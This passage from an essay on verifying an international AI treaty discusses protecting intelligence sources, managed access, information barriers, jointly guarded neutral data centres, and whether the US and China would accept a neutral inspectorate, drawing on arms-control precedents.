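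The simplest way to keep a source secret is to share only the conclusion. NATO's foreign ministers did this in 2018 when they endorsed the American finding about the Russian missile. This protects the source well, but it persuades only governments that already trust the accuser, and it gives the accused nothing specific to answer.

The accuser could instead let a few experts from third states examine the source in private and report whether it supports the accusation. Brazil could then rely on a Brazilian expert, which is much better than having to trust the accuser. India would have to trust the Brazilian expert or send its own, and each additional expert makes a leak more likely. The accused still couldn't rebut the evidence, because it wouldn't see it.

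Secret intelligence is probably best used to choose where inspectors look. American satellite photographs led the IAEA to ask for another visit to Yongbyon, but the main evidence against North Korea came from the IAEA's own samples. If inspectors acting on a tip find 3,000 undeclared chips, nobody has to reveal the informant. If the host state moves the chips first, the tip is worth little as public evidence.

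Inspectors could still expose a source by going straight to the place the source identified. Routine visits help to hide which visits were based on tips. If a treaty body makes forty surprise visits a year and chooses ten of them from tips, there is only a 25% chance that a tip prompted any given visit, so the host has less reason to look for an informant.

Host states will also fear that inspectors might pass their secrets to other governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December. A body that accepts tips from governments would therefore need a strict rule against passing anything back to them. The IAEA's template already forbids staff to give a state's information to other governments.

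### The host's secrets

A data centre may hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. It may also hold customers' private data and military work. The information that would show compliance may therefore also make the host less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

Under managed access, inspectors may enter the site, but the host can cover or close off anything unrelated to the treaty. A state that restricts access under the test-ban treaty must make every reasonable effort to show compliance some other way, and may not use secrecy to hide a violation. The inspectors' report must describe how much access they got. The IAEA's template allows its staff to examine sensitive designs on the state's premises, so no copy leaves the country.

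This keeps the evidence easy to explain to other governments, but if a site has 50 halls and the host may close any five, a cheat would put undeclared chips in one of those five. Inspectors could ask for a limited test of every closed hall, such as metering its electricity. Without such tests, a report that they saw 45 of the 50 halls would sound much more reassuring than it should.

An information barrier is an instrument that measures something secret and displays only the kind of answer agreed in advance. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed one for plutonium from nuclear weapons. A detector would examine a closed container and show a green or red light, without displaying readings that might reveal the weapon's design. The three parties built prototypes but never used them for routine inspections. An AI version could read a company's training records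 and show green if a run had used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if the monitor can choose the questions. If it may ask whether a run was in the lower or upper half of the permitted range, then ask the same about that half, and so on, ten questions will narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the range. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

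The light persuades only people who trust the box, so both governments would need to examine the box and show third states that they had. A red light also gives the accused country very little to reply to. If the box wrongly showed red for one in 200 honest training runs, a country with 400 honest runs to check each year would face about two false accusations a year and have to reveal more information to clear itself of each. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the box, but Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at large scale for now, and some kinds convince only the government that receives them.

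Military chips are even harder to monitor, because their location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a shipping container full of chips and seal it. The host could then move it anywhere, while sensors inside reported that nobody had opened it. A ping would reveal the location, so these chips would have to be exempt from location checks. The monitor could also find them by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors detected it. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and it seems a poor fit for a treaty that is mainly about missing chips.

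### A data centre that both sides guard

The most ambitious remedy in their 2025 report, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a neutral data centre that both the host and the monitor have verified. It would work roughly like this:

1. While the host's chips are running, they produce commitments to the data and code that they use. Everyone can see the commitments.
2. When the monitor wants to check a model, the host sends the encrypted records to the neutral centre. Machines there recompute the hashes to confirm that these are the original records.
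3. The monitor sends its own tests, which it may also want to hide so that the host can't prepare for them.
4. The machines run the tests using code that both sides have reviewed, and release only the result.
5. The machines erase the host's records.

A third country or an international institution would control the building. Both rivals would inspect it before use and monitor it continuously, and nothing could go in or out unless both agreed. Because a raid could expose both sides' secrets, each might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the machines. Harack and colleagues suggest building several centres in different countries, so that no single host could extract favours by threatening to close its centre.

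If a program cannot settle a case, a human assessor could study the parts of the records that the host agreed to show and send out one bit for each judgement. Harack and colleagues mention that this signal could be as simple as a flag that people outside can see. Governments have some experience of controlled access to sensitive material, since Microsoft and Huawei let officials examine source code in secure rooms.

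But nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. The most extreme restriction would be to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most situations. Even the employment ban would put off many of the people best able to do the job.

The working draft that recommends duplicate machines would put the sealed examination inside the host's data centre. Hosts would probably prefer that, because a model's weights would never leave the country. The neutral centre should produce more persuasive evidence, since the accused would not control the building. China would also have approved the code before anyone knew the result, so it would have difficulty dismissing an unwelcome one as an American fabrication.

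Erasing the records would prevent anyone from repeating the test. A treaty could require hosts to keep their records for several years, so that a second centre could check them against the same commitments. It should also treat wiping the machines during a test like refusing an inspection. Otherwise a host could destroy the evidence whenever a test seemed to be going badly.

Harack and colleagues think that construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but that its security problems have "no publicly-known robust solutions". They call the centre's feasibility a major crux for AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists jointly built neutral data centres among the options. Like Harack and colleagues, the board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount.

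Even a perfect centre would examine only the records a host sent it. It could confirm that a declared training run stayed under the limit, but it could not help find the ten missing chips.

### Who would issue the findings

The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 have much more detail about collecting evidence than about judging it. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution. They distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body does the checking itself, from indirect verification through the checked state's own regulator. With indirect verification, an international organisation might check only that each country's regulator applies the agreed standards, as in civil aviation. Monitors would probably prefer direct checks, and host states indirect ones. Indirect checks would be weak evidence in a dispute, because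 a third country such as Brazil would have as much reason to doubt a Chinese regulator's clean report on a Chinese data centre as to doubt an American accusation against that data centre.

The six-layer framework by Baker and colleagues, led by researchers at RAND, is mainly a plan for gathering evidence, both to confirm that declared uses of chips are honest and to find undeclared ones. Some verification devices could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, because verification could otherwise concentrate power. The same argument applies to findings of violations, since a false one could be used to justify sanctions.

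The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their own government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out chips would check the notification before granting access. This would give an international body a register of large training runs to compare with other evidence, but keeping a register is a much smaller role than ruling that a state has cheated.

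MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that goes further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training, and a new technical body would verify the limits, with inspections of suspected sites. This approach most resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its 2026 summary of earlier research, MIRI also suggests that inspectors might count chips under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and no neutral body ruled on what they found.

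### Would great powers accept a neutral body?

A neutral body would help most the states that can't check the evidence themselves. Harack and colleagues write that institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states need complicated procedures for working together. A neutral body's permanent staff can also visit sites and build up records for years before any dispute, and its members can share the cost of laboratories.

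There are good reasons to doubt that the United States and China would submit to an international inspectorate. The IAEA's full inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons, so the great powers helped design a system that mostly checks other countries. An AI treaty would mostly have to check the great powers themselves, because they own most of the chips that matter. The test-ban treaty would treat all states equally, and thirty years later neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

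The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that checks built into hardware are particularly attractive where it is hard to find a third party that everyone trusts. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on these checks. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility". Even with such hardware, somebody has to decide what follows when rival machines give conflicting results.

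The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that major powers will accept international inspectors. The United States, Russia and China all admit inspectors from the OPCW, who watched the United States destroy the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids the OPCW to send samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. An accusation against the United States would therefore rest on analysis by laboratories in the United States.

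Russia's conduct over Syria supports both sides. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. Most of the states that voted acted on the findings even though a great power had rejected them. They might have been more cautious if Russia itself had been accused.

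Washington and Beijing might accept a body with a narrower job than the IAEA's Board. They could inspect each other directly and give the body a copy of every signed record, and it could publish the data as the test-ban organisation does. The body could also hold the third signing key and report when it could not verify that a country's chips were where they should be. Brazil could then examine the evidence, and Washington and Beijing would keep the right to draw their own conclusions.

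They would still have to agree on how many votes that report needed. If it required 30 votes out of 51, as a test-ban inspection does, an accused state could block it by persuading 22 members to vote no or abstain. A great power that trades with most of the world might manage that without answering the evidence.
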